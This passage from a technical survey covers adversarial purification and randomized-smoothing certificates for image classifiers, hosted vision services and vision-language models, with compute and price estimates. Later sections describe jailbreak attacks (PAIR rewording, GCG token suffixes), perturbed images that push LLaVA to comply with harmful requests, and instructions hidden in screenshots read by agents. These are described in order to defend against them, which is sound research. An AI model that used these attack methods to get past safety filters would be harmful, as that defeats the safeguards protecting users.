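| 150 | 0.20 | 35.3 | 0.24 | 15.6 |

Purification shrinks the ball of nearby inputs towards a point other than the original image. On average, attacked images were 1.08 from their originals before purification and 3.64 afterward, which contradicts the usual explanation that purification restores the clean image. The classifier is still fragile around the new point, but the perturbation that reaches it is about a quarter as long.

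Liu and Wei conclude from a theoretical analysis that diffusion models mainly compress changes that make an image look unnatural and largely preserve changes from one natural image to another. This may be why the smooth perturbations of Kassis and colleagues survive purification so well.

### Improved purifiers

Lee and Kim responded by varying the noise over eight successive purifications of each image. On CIFAR-10, they use 30 noising steps in each of the first four rounds, 50 in each of the next two and 125 in each of the last two. They repeat this ten times and combine the results. Robust accuracy under PGD with EOT rose from 46.8% to 55.8% on CIFAR-10 with the smaller Wide-ResNet and from 38.7% to 42.2% on ImageNet. One CIFAR-10 prediction then takes 4,700 diffusion calls, nearly half as many as a one-shot certificate. Lee and Kim used surrogate gradients for this test, so exact gradients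 might lower the figures.

ADBM changes the diffusion model instead. Ordinary diffusion models learn to go from a noisy clean image back to the clean image, whereas the purifier receives noisy attacked images. Li and colleagues fine-tune the model on images of the form

xₜ = √ᾱₜ · (x + εₐ) + √(1 − ᾱₜ) · z − kₜεₐ,

where εₐ is an adversarial perturbation computed against the frozen classifier. The factor kₜ rises from 0 at the starting timestep to 1 at the end, so the model learns to remove the perturbation gradually. Fine-tuning takes about a tenth of the original training steps.

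The next table shows their CIFAR-10 results with the larger Wide-ResNet, in percent. The adversarially trained network and ADBM were both trained only on ℓ∞ attacks.

| Defense | Clean | ℓ∞ 8/255 | ℓ1 12 | ℓ2 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training with generated images | 93.3 | 70.7 | 8.5 | 29.0 |
| DiffPure with guidance | 93.2 | 22.1 | 28.7 | 35.7 |
| DiffPure | 92.5 | 42.2 | 44.3 | 60.8 |
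| ADBM | 91.9 | 47.7 | 49.6 | 63.3 |

ADBM scores two to five points higher than DiffPure. Both are much less robust than an adversarially trained classifier to the attack it was trained on, and much more robust to the other two. Their advantage on those two attacks is the best argument for purification, although the comparison runs each purifier only once per image, and the purifiers would do worse if the attacker could retry. Adding guidance, which was intended as an improvement, halves DiffPure's ℓ∞ robustness.

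Li and colleagues also tested attackers who cannot compute gradients and must query the system or transfer perturbations from another model. Under these attacks on SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, DiffPure kept 92% accuracy on average and ADBM 93%, compared with 81% for the best adversarially trained network. These results are somewhat reassuring for anyone who trusts that attackers will never obtain the model.

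Other purifiers need retesting before anyone relies on their reported gains. *Purify++* (2023) combines newer diffusion models with tighter control of the randomness and claims state-of-the-art results in several CIFAR-10 tests. *Sample-Specific Noise Injection For Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2025) adapts the noise level to each image, but uses surrogate gradients in all its experiments.

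Adding purification to an adversarially trained classifier doesn't help. Lee and Kim found that it lowered one such network's robust accuracy from 69.0% to 58.2%, possibly because the classifier had learned to handle perturbed images rather than purified ones.

Of the changes to purification, voting brings it closest to a certificate. Kassis and colleagues use a majority vote over several purified copies instead of a single label, and report a partial gain against norm-bounded attacks. Lee and Kim found that a vote over 40 runs at t* = 200 raised standard accuracy by eight percentage points but left robust accuracy unchanged. With enough copies, CERTIFY could compute a certified radius for such a system, although only for small ℓ2 perturbations.

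### When purification alone is reasonable

Apart from sampling error, empirical robust accuracy is an upper bound on a defense's true robust accuracy, while certified accuracy is a lower bound for the smoothed classifier, so the two aren't interchangeable even when they describe the same kind of network. Empirical tests can cover ℓ∞ attacks and other threats that no available certificate covers, but their results hold only for attacks no stronger than those tested.

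Purification alone makes sense when the likely attacks are too large for an ℓ2 certificate, the attacker has no access to the model, and the system can limit repeated attempts. It also suits services that can run a few diffusion calls per image but not thousands. It is a poor choice for filtering spam or phishing because, as Kassis and colleagues point out, an attacker can submit the same input as often as necessary.

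Nie and colleagues note that purification is too slow for real-time use, because its running time grows with t*, and that it doesn't protect against changes to an image's colors, to which diffusion models are sensitive. Faster samplers have reduced the running time.

The owner of a purifier should attack it before deployment with exact gradients, at least 20 random runs per step and 200 iterations, then double both numbers to see whether accuracy still falls. The test report should include accuracy after one run and after ten, with and without an attack, and the robust accuracy of the classifier alone.

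## What certification costs in compute

Purification labels an image with anything from one diffusion call to a few thousand. A certificate for an ImageNet photograph normally takes about 10,000.

### The cost of one certified image

CERTIFY uses n₀ noisy copies to guess the label and n more to bound pA. If the base classifier makes K reconstructions of each copy, with b denoising steps per reconstruction, then the GPU time for one image is about

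time = (n₀ + n) · K · (b · t_D + t_F).

Here t_D is the time for one denoiser call and t_F the time for one classifier call. GPUs process copies in batches, so each is the time for a batch divided by the batch size. One-shot denoising has K = b = 1. The usual n₀ = 100 adds 1% when n is 10,000.

Computing the radius from the vote counts takes almost no time. *It's Simplex! Disaggregating Measures to Improve Certified Robustness* (2023) reports that each radius formula takes under 0.1 seconds on a P100 GPU, less than the time needed to process 100 noisy copies. Since the copies are independent, many GPUs can share the work, which shortens the running time but not the total GPU time.

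With a large diffusion model, the denoising time t_D makes up most of the total. In the DiffSmooth timings on ImageNet, denoising 10,000 copies took 553 seconds and classifying them with a ResNet-50 took 11 seconds. A bigger classifier such as BEiT large takes longer, but most of the time savings still have to come from a faster denoiser or fewer copies.

### Measured speeds on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

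On CIFAR-10, Carlini and colleagues ran 825 images per second through the diffusion model and the ViT together, using one A100 GPU and batches of 1,000. At that speed, certifying one image with 100,000 noisy copies takes 121 seconds. Certifying the full test set of 10,000 images takes 14 GPU-days at one noise level and 42 at all three. Jeong and Shin report a similar speed, about 10 seconds for 10,000 copies on one A100.

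A classifier without a denoiser is much faster to certify. Súkeník and colleagues needed about 15 seconds for 100,000 copies of a CIFAR-10 image, roughly an eighth of the time it takes with a denoiser. The comparison is rough because the hardware and classifier may differ.

For ImageNet, Carlini and colleagues report a latency of 1.5 seconds "per image" on an A100 at batch size 32. Certifying an image with 10,100 noisy copies takes 4.2 hours if that is the time for each copy, or about 8 minutes if it is the time for a batch of 32.

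Later timings fit only the batch reading, which implies 21 copies per second:

- The DiffSmooth total of 564 seconds for 10,000 copies works out at 18 per second.
- Jeong and Shin report about 5 minutes per image with 10,000 copies, using eight V100 GPUs. That is 33 copies per second, or four per GPU if all eight worked on the same image.
- Chen and colleagues estimate that DensePure's 4 million diffusion calls for one ImageNet image take about 300,000 seconds on an RTX 3090, or 13 calls per second.
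- *Dual Randomized Smoothing* spent about 5,400 GPU-hours in 2025 certifying ImageNet training images. If that covered all 1.28 million images at two noise levels with 100 copies each, its GPUs handled about 13 copies per second.

Under the other reading, an A100 would process fewer than one copy per second, several times slower than the older V100, so eight minutes per image is almost certainly right. At that rate, certifying the 1,000 test images of the 2022 experiments takes about 5.5 GPU-days per noise level, instead of 175.

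These speeds also show how much compute the diffusion model adds on ImageNet. *RRISE* gives 1,500 GPU-hours for the full validation set with 100,000 copies per image. That is about 930 copies per second, which is consistent with running a ResNet-50 without a denoiser. With the diffusion model, at 21 copies per second, the same job would take 65,000 GPU-hours, or more than seven years on one GPU.

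### Answering a query

A test set needs to be certified only once for each version of the system. In daily use, the system usually needs only a label, which PREDICT can compute from far fewer noisy copies of the input.

The statistical test in PREDICT sets a minimum number of noisy copies. Carlini and colleagues mention 10 copies as an example of a small vote, but with an error probability of 0.001, PREDICT can never return an answer from 10. If two labels were equally likely, all 10 copies would agree with probability 2/1,024, or about 0.002, so PREDICT needs at least 11 copies, and with 11 they must all agree. With 100 copies split between two labels, the winner needs at least 67 votes.

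Processing 100 noisy copies of an ImageNet image takes about 5 seconds on an A100. At that rate, a service with a million queries a day would need 54 of these GPUs. Without smoothing, the classifier would process each image only once. For images the size of CIFAR-10's, 100 copies take 0.12 seconds, and the same traffic would need fewer than two GPUs.

Most queries don't need more than 100 noisy copies. In Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet test at σ = 0.25, PREDICT abstained on 12% of images with 100 copies. If the system drew another 10,000 copies only for those images, the average would be 1,300 copies per query. The two tests would have to split the allowed error probability, for example 0.0005 each, which would raise the abstention rate slightly.

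PREDICT returns a label without a certified radius. Test-set results indicate how often such labels are robust on similar images, but not whether a particular label is. A user who wants a guarantee for each answer has to run CERTIFY on every query, which takes about eight minutes per photograph with 10,000 noisy copies.

### Counting network calls

Counting calls to the diffusion model makes the comparison independent of hardware. The table covers CIFAR-10 and leaves out the 100 copies used to guess the label. The times assume 825 calls per second for every method, so they are rough for those that use other networks or fewer classifier calls.

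| Method | Calls per noisy copy | Noisy copies | Calls per image | Time on one A100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot denoising | 1 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 2 minutes |
| DensePure, 10 votes of 2 steps | 20 | 100,000 | 2 million | 40 minutes |
| Deterministic sampler | 35 | 100,000 | 3.5 million | 71 minutes |
| DensePure, 40 votes of 10 steps | 400 | 100,000 | 40 million | 13 hours |
| APNDC, 100 noise levels | 1,001 | 10,000 | 10 million | 3.4 hours |
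| APNDC, 1,000 noise levels | 10,001 | 10,000 | 100 million | 34 hours |

Certifying the full test set with the deterministic sampler, which Carlini and colleagues did not use for certification, would have taken about 490 GPU-days per noise level. By this estimate, even the 500 images that Xiao and colleagues certified with DensePure took about 280 GPU-days per noise level.

Chen and colleagues report totals for CIFAR-10 that are ten times too high. Their formula multiplies the number of noisy copies by the numbers of noise levels and labels. With 10,000 copies and 10 labels, this gives 10 million calls for 100 noise levels and 100 million for 1,000, but the paper reports 100 million and one billion. It also reports 400 million for DensePure, although 100,000 copies times 400 calls per copy is 40 million.

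All three totals are wrong by the same factor, so the paper's claim that APNDC with 100 noise levels needs a quarter of DensePure's calls still holds. The saving comes entirely from using a tenth as many noisy copies, because APNDC makes 2.5 times as many calls per copy as DensePure. APNDC's best certified accuracy at radius 0.5, 70.7%, comes from the version with 1,000 noise levels, which makes 2.5 times as many calls as DensePure in total and 25 times as many per copy.

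On ImageNet, one-shot denoising takes about 10,000 calls per image and DensePure takes 4 million. At 21 calls per second on an A100, DensePure needs about 52 hours per image. Chen and colleagues estimate 3.5 days on an RTX 3090. Certifying DensePure's 500 test images therefore takes three to five GPU-years for each noise level.

Chen and colleagues give a time of 3 million seconds for APNDC on ImageNet without label pruning. This covers 100 million calls on images of 64 × 64 pixels, or 33 per second. With pruning, they give 100,000 seconds, which at the same speed is enough for about 3.3 million calls, or 3,300 per noisy copy.

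The number of calls in *Adaptive Diffusion Denoised Smoothing* varies by image because the guided steps end when the privacy budget runs out. With 20 timesteps and five votes, each noisy copy takes between 20 and 100 calls. At 21 calls per second, one image would take between 2.6 and 13 hours, which may explain why the 2025 experiments covered only 250 images.

### Using fewer copies

Cutting the number of copies, n, reduces compute proportionally but also shrinks the certified radius. If 95% of an image's copies get the right label at σ = 0.5, the radius is 0.79 with 10,000 copies, 0.72 with 1,000 and 0.51 with 100. Compared with using 10,000 copies, cutting compute by a factor of 10 shrinks this image's radius by 9%, and cutting it by a factor of 100 shrinks the radius by 35%.

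The 5.5 GPU-days that certify 1,000 ImageNet images with 10,000 noisy copies each would also certify 10,000 images with 1,000 copies each. Near 50% accuracy, this would cut the 95% margin of error from three percentage points to one. The measured certified accuracy would be slightly too low because every certified radius shrinks. Even so, using more images with fewer copies is better for comparing two systems at radii well below the largest that can be certified.

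The number of copies needed depends mainly on the ratio of the target radius to σ. With α = 0.001, certifying a radius of σ takes at least 40 copies, even if the classifier gives them all the same label. A radius of 2σ takes at least 301, and 3σ at least 5,114. A higher σ therefore reduces the number of copies needed for a given radius, provided the classifier can still recognize the images.

### Stopping early

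Most images don't need the full number of copies if the owner only wants to know whether the radius reaches some fixed value r. *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers* (2021), by Horváth, Müller and colleagues, describes a staged procedure for this case:

1. Choose r and a list of s sample sizes, each much larger than the one before.
2. Draw the first batch of copies and compute the bound on pA with failure probability α/s instead of α.
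3. If the bound is high enough for radius r, certify the image and stop.
4. If an upper bound on pA shows that r is out of reach, give up on the image and stop.
5. Otherwise move on to the next batch, using only fresh copies.

Each extra test adds a chance of a false certificate. Dividing α by s, the Bonferroni correction, keeps the total chance at α or below.

Suppose r = 0.5, σ = 0.5, and the stages use 100, 1,000 and 10,000 copies. Certification needs a lower bound on pA of at least 0.841. In the first stage, this takes 96 of 100 votes, compared with 95 without the correction. An image with 50 votes clearly won't reach the bound, so the procedure stops without certifying it. If 70% of images stop at the first stage, 20% at the second and 10% at the last, the average is 1,400 copies per image, about a seventh of the number in a single run with 10,000.

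The result shows only whether the radius is at least r, so it can't produce a table of certified accuracy at several radii. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024) also criticizes a version with stages of 100, 1,000, 10,000 and 120,000 copies, because it always abstains on hard images and because splitting α evenly weakens the early stages, which have few copies. The paper describes a two-phase alternative for users who want the radius itself. A small first sample gives a crude estimate of pA, which is used to choose a main sample large enough that the radius loses roughly no more than a chosen amount.

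Staged certification suits an owner with a fixed requirement, such as "robust to 0.5". It also makes certificates on live queries more realistic. In the example above, an easy ImageNet photograph would need 100 copies to guess the label and 100 to certify it, which would take about 10 seconds on an A100.

Multi-scale smoothing stops early, so using three noise levels takes an average of 1.5 full runs per image on CIFAR-10, and three at worst. Dual smoothing always takes two.

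### Cheaper denoisers

Taking fewer steps is the easiest way to reduce the compute that denoising needs. Xiao and colleagues name running time as DensePure's main limitation, and their faster setting, with 10 votes of two steps each, takes a twentieth of the calls. A consistency model gives nearly all the benefit of the multi-step sampler with the compute of one-shot denoising, but the classifier's owner has to find or train one at the right image size.

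Network size and image size matter just as much. The CIFAR-10 pipeline, whose diffusion model has 50 million parameters, runs about 39 times as fast as the ImageNet pipeline, whose model has 552 million. Denoising photographs at 64 × 64 pixels would probably be only two or three times as fast as at full size, judging by Chen and colleagues' rates of 33 and 13 calls per second, and it would lower certified accuracy at a given radius.

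*Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* (2023) suggests pruning, which removes weights from a network, and quantization, which stores them with fewer bits. In denoised smoothing with a diffusion model, the diffusion model should be compressed first because it takes most of the running time. The owner has to compress before certifying, because the certificate covers only the version of the models that CERTIFY ran.

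Latent-space diffusion models are faster because they work on a compressed image, but the smoothing noise is no longer Gaussian after compression, which would probably lower pA a lot. Adding the noise to the latent instead gives a radius in latent space, which does not directly bound changes to the pixels.

Leaving out the denoiser saves the most time. A 2026 paper reports that certifying from a pretrained network's internal representations is 9 to 12 times faster. If that holds, an eight-minute certification would take less than a minute, but the method requires access to the classifier's internals.

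### Reusing samples

*It's Simplex!* applies several radius formulas to probabilities estimated from the same votes, so trying another formula takes almost no extra compute. A tighter formula also needs fewer noisy copies, because it can reach the same radius with a looser bound on pA. An owner who saves the vote counts for every label, instead of only the final radius, can apply a better formula later without running the networks again.

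Denoised images can also be reused across classifiers, because neither the noise nor the denoiser depends on the classifier. An owner comparing five classifiers at one σ can denoise once and classify five times. In the DiffSmooth timings, each additional ResNet-50 would take 11 seconds per image instead of 564. Storing 10,000 denoised copies of 1,000 images at 256 × 256 pixels takes about 2 terabytes without compression. Rounding the color values for storage is harmless if the deployed system rounds them the same way. After choosing the best classifier, the owner should certify it with fresh noise, because its lead on the stored copies may be due to chance.

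Similar models can share part of a certificate. *Rethinking Randomized Smoothing from the Perspective of Scalability* points to Incremental Randomized Smoothing, which certifies a modified network using the work already done for the original. The saving relies on a simple inequality. If the two models disagree on at most a share ζ of the noisy copies, then

pA of the new model ≥ pA of the old model − ζ.

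Suppose the old model has a lower bound of 0.95 on pA at σ = 0.5, which gives a radius of 0.82. The owner runs the new model on 1,000 of the old noisy copies and finds no disagreement. With failure probability 0.001, ζ is at most 0.007, so the new model's pA is at least 0.943 and its radius at least 0.79. Certifying the new model from scratch with 1,000 copies would give about 0.75. The failure probabilities of the two bounds add, giving 0.002 in this example.

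Reusing the old certificate works after a light quantization or a small update to the classifier. Fine-tuning on denoised images deliberately changes many predictions, so ζ, the disagreement between the old and new classifiers, would be too large for the old certificate to help, even though the new classifier is better.

The inequality could also extend a fast model's certificate to a slow one. *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* mentions a method that certifies a faster auxiliary network and transfers the certificate to the original. An owner could certify a small custom denoiser with 100,000 noisy copies, then measure on 1,000 copies how often the full diffusion pipeline disagrees with it. The two would have to agree on almost every copy. On ImageNet at radius 0.5, the custom denoisers certified 33% of images and the diffusion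 pipeline 71%, so the transferred certificate would be useless for many images.

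## Certifying hosted models and foundation models

Denoised smoothing also works on a model that the defender can reach only through a paid service, because CERTIFY needs only the model's predicted labels. The defender can add the noise and run the denoiser before sending the inputs to the service. The theorem holds for models of any size, including commercial models with billions of weights.

### Four commercial vision services

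Salman and colleagues tested denoised smoothing in 2020 on the image-labeling services of Microsoft Azure, Google Cloud, AWS and Clarifai. Each service returns a list of labels with confidence scores, and the team took the top label as the classification. They drew 100 random images from the ImageNet validation set and made 100 noisy copies of each at σ = 0.25. They certified each service without a denoiser, with a denoiser trained on MSE alone, and with denoisers fine-tuned against surrogate classifiers.

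Both kinds of denoiser did better than no denoiser on all four services. The fine-tuned denoisers were generally best, even though they were trained without using the services.

The radii had to be small because the budget allowed only 100 copies per image. With α = 0.001, 100 matching votes certify a radius of 0.38, 99 certify 0.34, and CERTIFY abstains if there are fewer than 66. When Salman and colleagues used 1,000 copies on Azure, certified accuracy rose, as expected, since the maximum radius is then 0.62.

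The services choose labels from their own vocabularies, not from ImageNet's 1,000 classes. One may return "animal" where another returns "terrier", and the broader label is less likely to change under noise. The results therefore can't be used to rank the services by robustness. They show that a customer can certify the top label's stability without the provider's help, but not that the label is useful.

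### When the provider changes the model

A provider can replace its model without telling customers, whose old certificates no longer apply to the new model. Customers can look for such a change by sending the same set of images at regular intervals. If a label changes, either the model was updated or the service answers at random, but an update can also leave all of these labels unchanged.

After a hosted model is updated, a customer can use the disagreement bound of incremental smoothing to reuse part of the old work, but only if they saved the label of each noisy copy and either the copies themselves or their random seeds. The customer has to check saved copies for every certified image, and checking 1,000 takes a tenth of the queries of a full run with 10,000.

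An update in the middle of a run is harder to handle, because the votes then come from two different base classifiers. A service can assign each query at random to one of several versions without causing this problem, as long as the proportions stay fixed, because the theorem allows a random base classifier. A service whose answers depend on earlier queries violates the assumption of independent votes.

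### Models whose classes the user writes

OpenAI's CLIP turns an image and a written description into two lists of numbers, called embeddings, and measures how well they match. A user can build a classifier from any list of class names by choosing the description that best matches the image. But each new wording creates a new classifier, which would normally need its own certificate.

Nirala, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *Fast Certification of Vision-Language Models Using Incremental Randomized Smoothing*, first tried to transfer certificates between wordings. Even wordings with nearly identical embeddings produced very different values of pA, contrary to their expectations. At σ = 0.25, only about 30% of ImageNet images had a known wording that disagreed with the new one on less than 1% of noisy copies. The rest needed a full run, so the average speedup for a CLIP model with a ResNet-50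 was only 1.32×. At σ = 1.0, the method was slightly slower than certifying from scratch.

Their better method stores the embeddings of all 100,000 noisy copies and compares them with each new set of descriptions. This works because the image embedding doesn't depend on the wording. Certifying an image for a new wording then takes 1.44 seconds instead of 67, and the certificate is exactly the one a full run on those copies would give. The embeddings take up about 205 MB per image and noise level. Replacing them with a fitted Gaussian distribution cuts this to 8.4 MB, but the resulting radii sometimes exceed the true certified ones. Lowering pA by 1% removed the excess in their tests, but this doesn't prove that it always will.

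The same storage would save even more with a diffusion denoiser. As with stored denoised images, the user should certify the final wording with fresh noise.

Nirala and colleagues used no denoiser, and CLIP's accuracy fell quickly as σ grew. Their certified radii also apply to the image after CLIP's preprocessing, and they report that certified robustness in the original pixels is very limited. As a rough estimate, a radius of 0.5 after preprocessing is about 0.13 on the 0-to-1 scale, because CLIP divides color values by about 0.27. Enlarging a CIFAR-10 image from 32 to 224 pixels a side also multiplies the ℓ2 norm of a smooth perturbation by about seven, which reduces the radius to about 0.02.

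A suitable denoiser may not exist for medical images. PromptSmooth adapts the text input instead. According to *Taming Vision-Language Models for Medical Image Analysis* (2025), it learns text prompts that keep a medical image-text model accurate at several levels of Gaussian noise, with much less computation. Learning a prompt usually requires gradients from the model, so PromptSmooth suits a hospital that runs the model itself better than a customer who can only query it.

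### Voting on free-form answers

An assistant that answers in sentences has no fixed list of labels. Two refusals with different wording would count as votes for different classes, and no answer would ever reach a majority. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, solve this by having a second language model, which they call an oracle, sort the answers into classes. They describe three uses:

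- For content moderation, the oracle labels each answer harmful or harmless.
- For a robot with a fixed set of commands, each command is already a class, and the oracle only corrects typing errors.
- For general questions, the oracle groups answers that mean the same.

The third version compares each new answer with the earlier ones and starts a new group when none matches. The groups therefore depend on the order of the answers, and the procedure uses the same samples to choose the winning group and to count its votes. A cleaner procedure would take the most common answer from a first batch as a fixed reference, then check only whether each new answer means the same thing. The votes would then be independent and yes-or-no, so the usual bound would apply.

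An oracle can be wrong. Suppose it errs with probability e on every answer, in either direction. If q is the lower bound computed from its verdicts, the lower bound on the true share of harmless answers is

p = (q − e)/(1 − 2e).

When q is above one half, p is at least q. Seferis and colleagues conclude that q is a safe lower bound on p even if e is unknown, provided e is below one half.

That conclusion holds only if the oracle's errors are equally likely in both directions. Suppose only 45% of the answers are harmless, and the oracle recognizes all of these but also passes 20% of the harmful ones. It then labels 0.45 + 0.55 × 0.2 = 56% of the answers harmless, and with enough samples CERTIFY certifies "harmless" for a model that mostly gives harmful answers. If the oracle passes at most a share e of harmful answers, p = (q − e)/(1 − e) is a valid bound whatever other errors it makes. But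 e must hold for the answers to this particular request, which may be harder to judge than average.

The certificate always holds if the oracle is treated as part of the base classifier, but it then guarantees only the oracle's majority verdict, and the answers could still be harmful. It also doesn't cover a newly generated answer, since a model that refuses on 90% of noisy copies still complies on the other 10%. The system should therefore send the user one of the sampled answers that the oracle placed in the majority class.

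The experiments used LLaVA 1.6, an open model that takes images and text, with a 9-billion-parameter Gemma 2 as the oracle. Each test combined an image with a harmful request, as in an earlier attack that used a perturbed image to make the model comply. Seferis and colleagues kept the text fixed and added noise to the image at σ = 0.5. With 10,000 noisy copies, the average certified radius was similar to that of image classifiers. With 100 copies, the radius was about half as large, close to the ratio of the ceilings for 100 and 10,000 copies (0.75 and 1.60), and certified accuracy was about 15% lower. For one of the four requests they show in detail, the model gave mostly harmful answers under noise, so no "harmless" certificate was possible.

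They used no denoiser, and this task hardly needs one. The request is in the text and the image can be unrelated to it, so the model can refuse without recognizing anything in the picture. Noise would reduce accuracy on questions about what a picture shows, as it does in classification, and these results don't indicate how large the certified radii would be for such questions.

### Masking words and letting the model fill the gaps

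Gaussian noise has no direct equivalent for words, so smoothing methods for text hide or replace some of them at random. A language model handles text full of gaps badly, just as an image classifier handles noisy pictures badly. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness for Large Language Models with Self-Denoising*, have the language model act as its own denoiser:

1. Mask a random share m of the words.
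2. Ask the model to complete the sentence so that it is fluent and keeps its meaning. When m is high, delete the masks instead.
3. Ask the model to classify the result.
4. Repeat with new masks and take the majority label.

The certificate covers replacing any words with any others, as long as at most a share d of the words changes. It doesn't cover added or deleted words. For a text of L words, the label c is certified if

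p_c − βΔ > 0.5, where Δ = 1 − C(L − dL, L − mL)/C(L, L − mL).

Here p_c is the lower bound on the probability of label c, and C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Δ is the probability that at least one changed word stays visible. When all changed words are masked, the model receives the same input as it would without the attack. β is the probability of label c on the original text when at least one of the changed positions is visible. Setting β = 1 always keeps the guarantee valid. Zhang and colleagues follow a procedure that approximates β by p_c, which allows larger radii but makes the guarantee an estimate instead of a proof.

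If 18 words of a 20-word review are masked and an attacker may change two words, the chance that both changed words are masked is 153/190, or 81%, so Δ is 0.19. With β = 1, the model must label about 70% of the masked copies correctly to certify the review, and each copy shows only two words.

For a single changed word, Δ equals the share of words left visible, 1 − m, so the condition becomes p_c > 0.5 + β(1 − m). With β = 1 or β = p_c, no label can meet this condition unless more than half the words are masked. *Advancing the Robustness of Large Language Models through Self-Denoised Smoothing* (Ji, Hou and colleagues, 2024) describes a later version of the method that switches from filling in the masked words to deleting the masks when the mask rate reaches 60%. Filling in the words can therefore help a certificate only at mask rates between 50% and 60%, and much of the certified gain may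 come from deleting the masks.

Both papers test Alpaca, a language model from 2023, on movie reviews (SST-2) and news topics (AG News). With up to 5% of the words changed, certified accuracy was 11.5% higher than with masking alone on the reviews and 26.3% higher on the news. These are probably relative gains, like the papers' other comparisons. Under an attack that misspells words, the defense raised accuracy from 52.0% to 64.5% on the reviews and from 58.5% to 70.0% on the news. Clean accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the undefended model's.

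Ji and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which are inputs that make a model answer requests it should refuse, on the 13-billion-parameter model Vicuna. One attack, PAIR, keeps rewording the request and was aimed directly at the defended model. Vicuna refused 28% of the time with no defense, 66% with 30% of the words masked, and 68% with self-denoising. Another attack, GCG, appends a string of odd tokens (words or word fragments). On GCG prompts made for the undefended model, Vicuna refused every time with self-denoising at 15% or 30% masking, compared with 86% to 88% for masking alone. None of these results is certified, because the mask rates are far below one half and GCG adds words, which the certificate doesn't allow.

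### Attacks on the text and the image together

An assistant that reads both text and images can be attacked through both at once, and separate certificates for text and images don't guarantee robustness to a joint attack. Each certificate holds only if the other input is unchanged, and its limit is calculated using the whole margin between the vote share and the threshold. Changes to the text and image that are each within their limits can therefore together exceed the margin.

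Delattre, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove a joint certificate for text and images in *Certified Robustness under Heterogeneous Perturbations via Hybrid Randomized Smoothing*. For every noisy pair of text and image, they compute the ratio of its likelihood under the attacked input to its likelihood under the original. Because the two kinds of noise are independent, this ratio is the product of a text part and an image part. As in the Gaussian case, the worst possible classifier keeps the original label on the pairs with the lowest ratios. The Gaussian part makes the ratio vary continuously, so a one-dimensional search can find the threshold below which this classifier keeps the label.

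They applied this to LLaVA-Guard, a model that labels text and images as safe or unsafe. The test set has 400 memes whose text and picture are each safe alone but unsafe together. The attacker may append tokens to the text and change the image within an ℓ2 radius. Smoothing replaces each appended token with a random one with probability 0.25. It also adds Gaussian noise to the image, then applies a denoiser in the style of Carlini and colleagues.

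The radii look large, at 3.76 on average with one added token. But the smoothed filter doesn't take a majority vote. It answers "unsafe" if the probability of that verdict exceeds τ = 0.000046, so the image-only radius becomes

R = σ(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(τ)).

Since Φ⁻¹(τ) is about −3.91, an input that the model flags on half of its noisy copies gets a radius of 3.91σ, where a majority vote would give zero. With 10,000 copies and the α of 0.01 used here, four flagged copies are enough for a certified "unsafe" verdict. This rule makes it very hard to hide unsafe content, but it also labels a harmless meme unsafe if the model flags one copy in a thousand. The certificate applies only to "unsafe" verdicts, so it doesn't protect safe inputs from false alarms.

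The average also covers only the 100 memes for which at least one method certified something. On the same memes, the joint certificate tolerated 3.07 added tokens, close to the 3.26 for smoothing the text alone. At σ = 0.5 and an image radius of 0.5, certified accuracy was 38% with three added tokens and close to zero with five or more. If the attacker may instead change tokens anywhere in the text, the average number of changes tolerated drops to 0.33. Delattre and colleagues explain that changing one or two words can often make an unsafe prompt safe, or the reverse. The classifier should then change its answer, so a larger certificate would be wrong.

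### Attacks outside the certified region

Most realistic attacks on an assistant are larger than these budgets. GCG suffixes are usually about 20 tokens long, and the joint certificate covers about three. An attacker who hides instructions in a screenshot might turn 1,000 white pixels black. This change has an ℓ2 norm of √3,000, or about 55, while the largest radius that can be certified at σ = 1.0 with 10,000 noisy copies is 3.20. Users who supply their own images can choose any picture, so there is no original image to measure the perturbation from.

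One reply is that certificates rule out changes people can't see, leaving attackers with visible ones that a person or a separate filter may catch. That works for a moderator who looks at the images, but not for an agent that reads web pages unattended. Another reply is to certify other kinds of change. Seferis and colleagues point to existing smoothing methods for rotations and similar transformations and for other norms, but acknowledge that no such list covers every attack.

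*Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports that current certificates mainly cover single components, such as the image encoder. It describes certifying the whole chain, from combining text and image to writing the answer and following instructions, as an open challenge. Even a certificate for the answer covers only one reply, whereas an agent acts on a long series of replies, and a change in one alters the inputs to the next.

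### Matching the denoiser to the data

The denoising shift is harder to predict for a hosted model because customers rarely know what data it was trained on. General assistants also receive screenshots, scanned forms and charts, and a diffusion model trained on photographs may turn the small print in these images into plausible but wrong characters.

Customers can still measure the shift on their own images, without labels, by counting how often the model gives the same answer for the clean and denoised versions. If agreement is poor, they can train a custom denoiser or, in many tasks, rewrite the text prompt, for example by adding that the image may be blurry.

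### Queries and price

For a hosted model, the service's fee can exceed the cost of denoising. Prices vary between providers, so this example assumes $1 per 1,000 images, and the totals are proportional to the actual price. The example uses σ = 0.25, α = 0.001 and 100 extra noisy copies of each image to guess its label.

| Copies for the bound | Queries per image | Price per image | Price for 1,000 test images | Largest possible radius |
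|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 200 | $0.20 | $200 | 0.38 |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | $1.10 | $1,100 | 0.62 |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | $10.10 | $10,100 | 0.80 |
| 100,000 | 100,100 | $100.10 | $100,100 | 0.95 |

Going from 1,000 to 10,000 copies adds $9 per image and raises the ceiling on the certified radius by 0.18. Doubling σ instead raises the ceiling at 1,000 copies to 1.23 without raising the fee, if the service still recognizes the denoised images. A customer who labels a million images a day by a vote of 100 copies would pay $100,000 a day, instead of $1,000 for one query per image. For free-form answers, the oracle adds a second model call to each query.

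Denoising 10,000 copies of an ImageNet photograph takes about eight minutes on an A100, or roughly $0.27 if the GPU rents for $2 an hour. A better denoiser is therefore worth paying for if it still returns one image per copy, because it adds no queries. DensePure votes over 40 reconstructions of each copy, which multiplies the query fee by 40, to about $400 per image.

Paying for 10,000 noisy copies of each image makes sense for a small test set that supports a published claim. For routine checks at a fixed radius, staged certification saves queries by stopping early on easy images. For a model that answers in text, 100 copies give about half the certified radius of 10,000 copies at a hundredth of the price.
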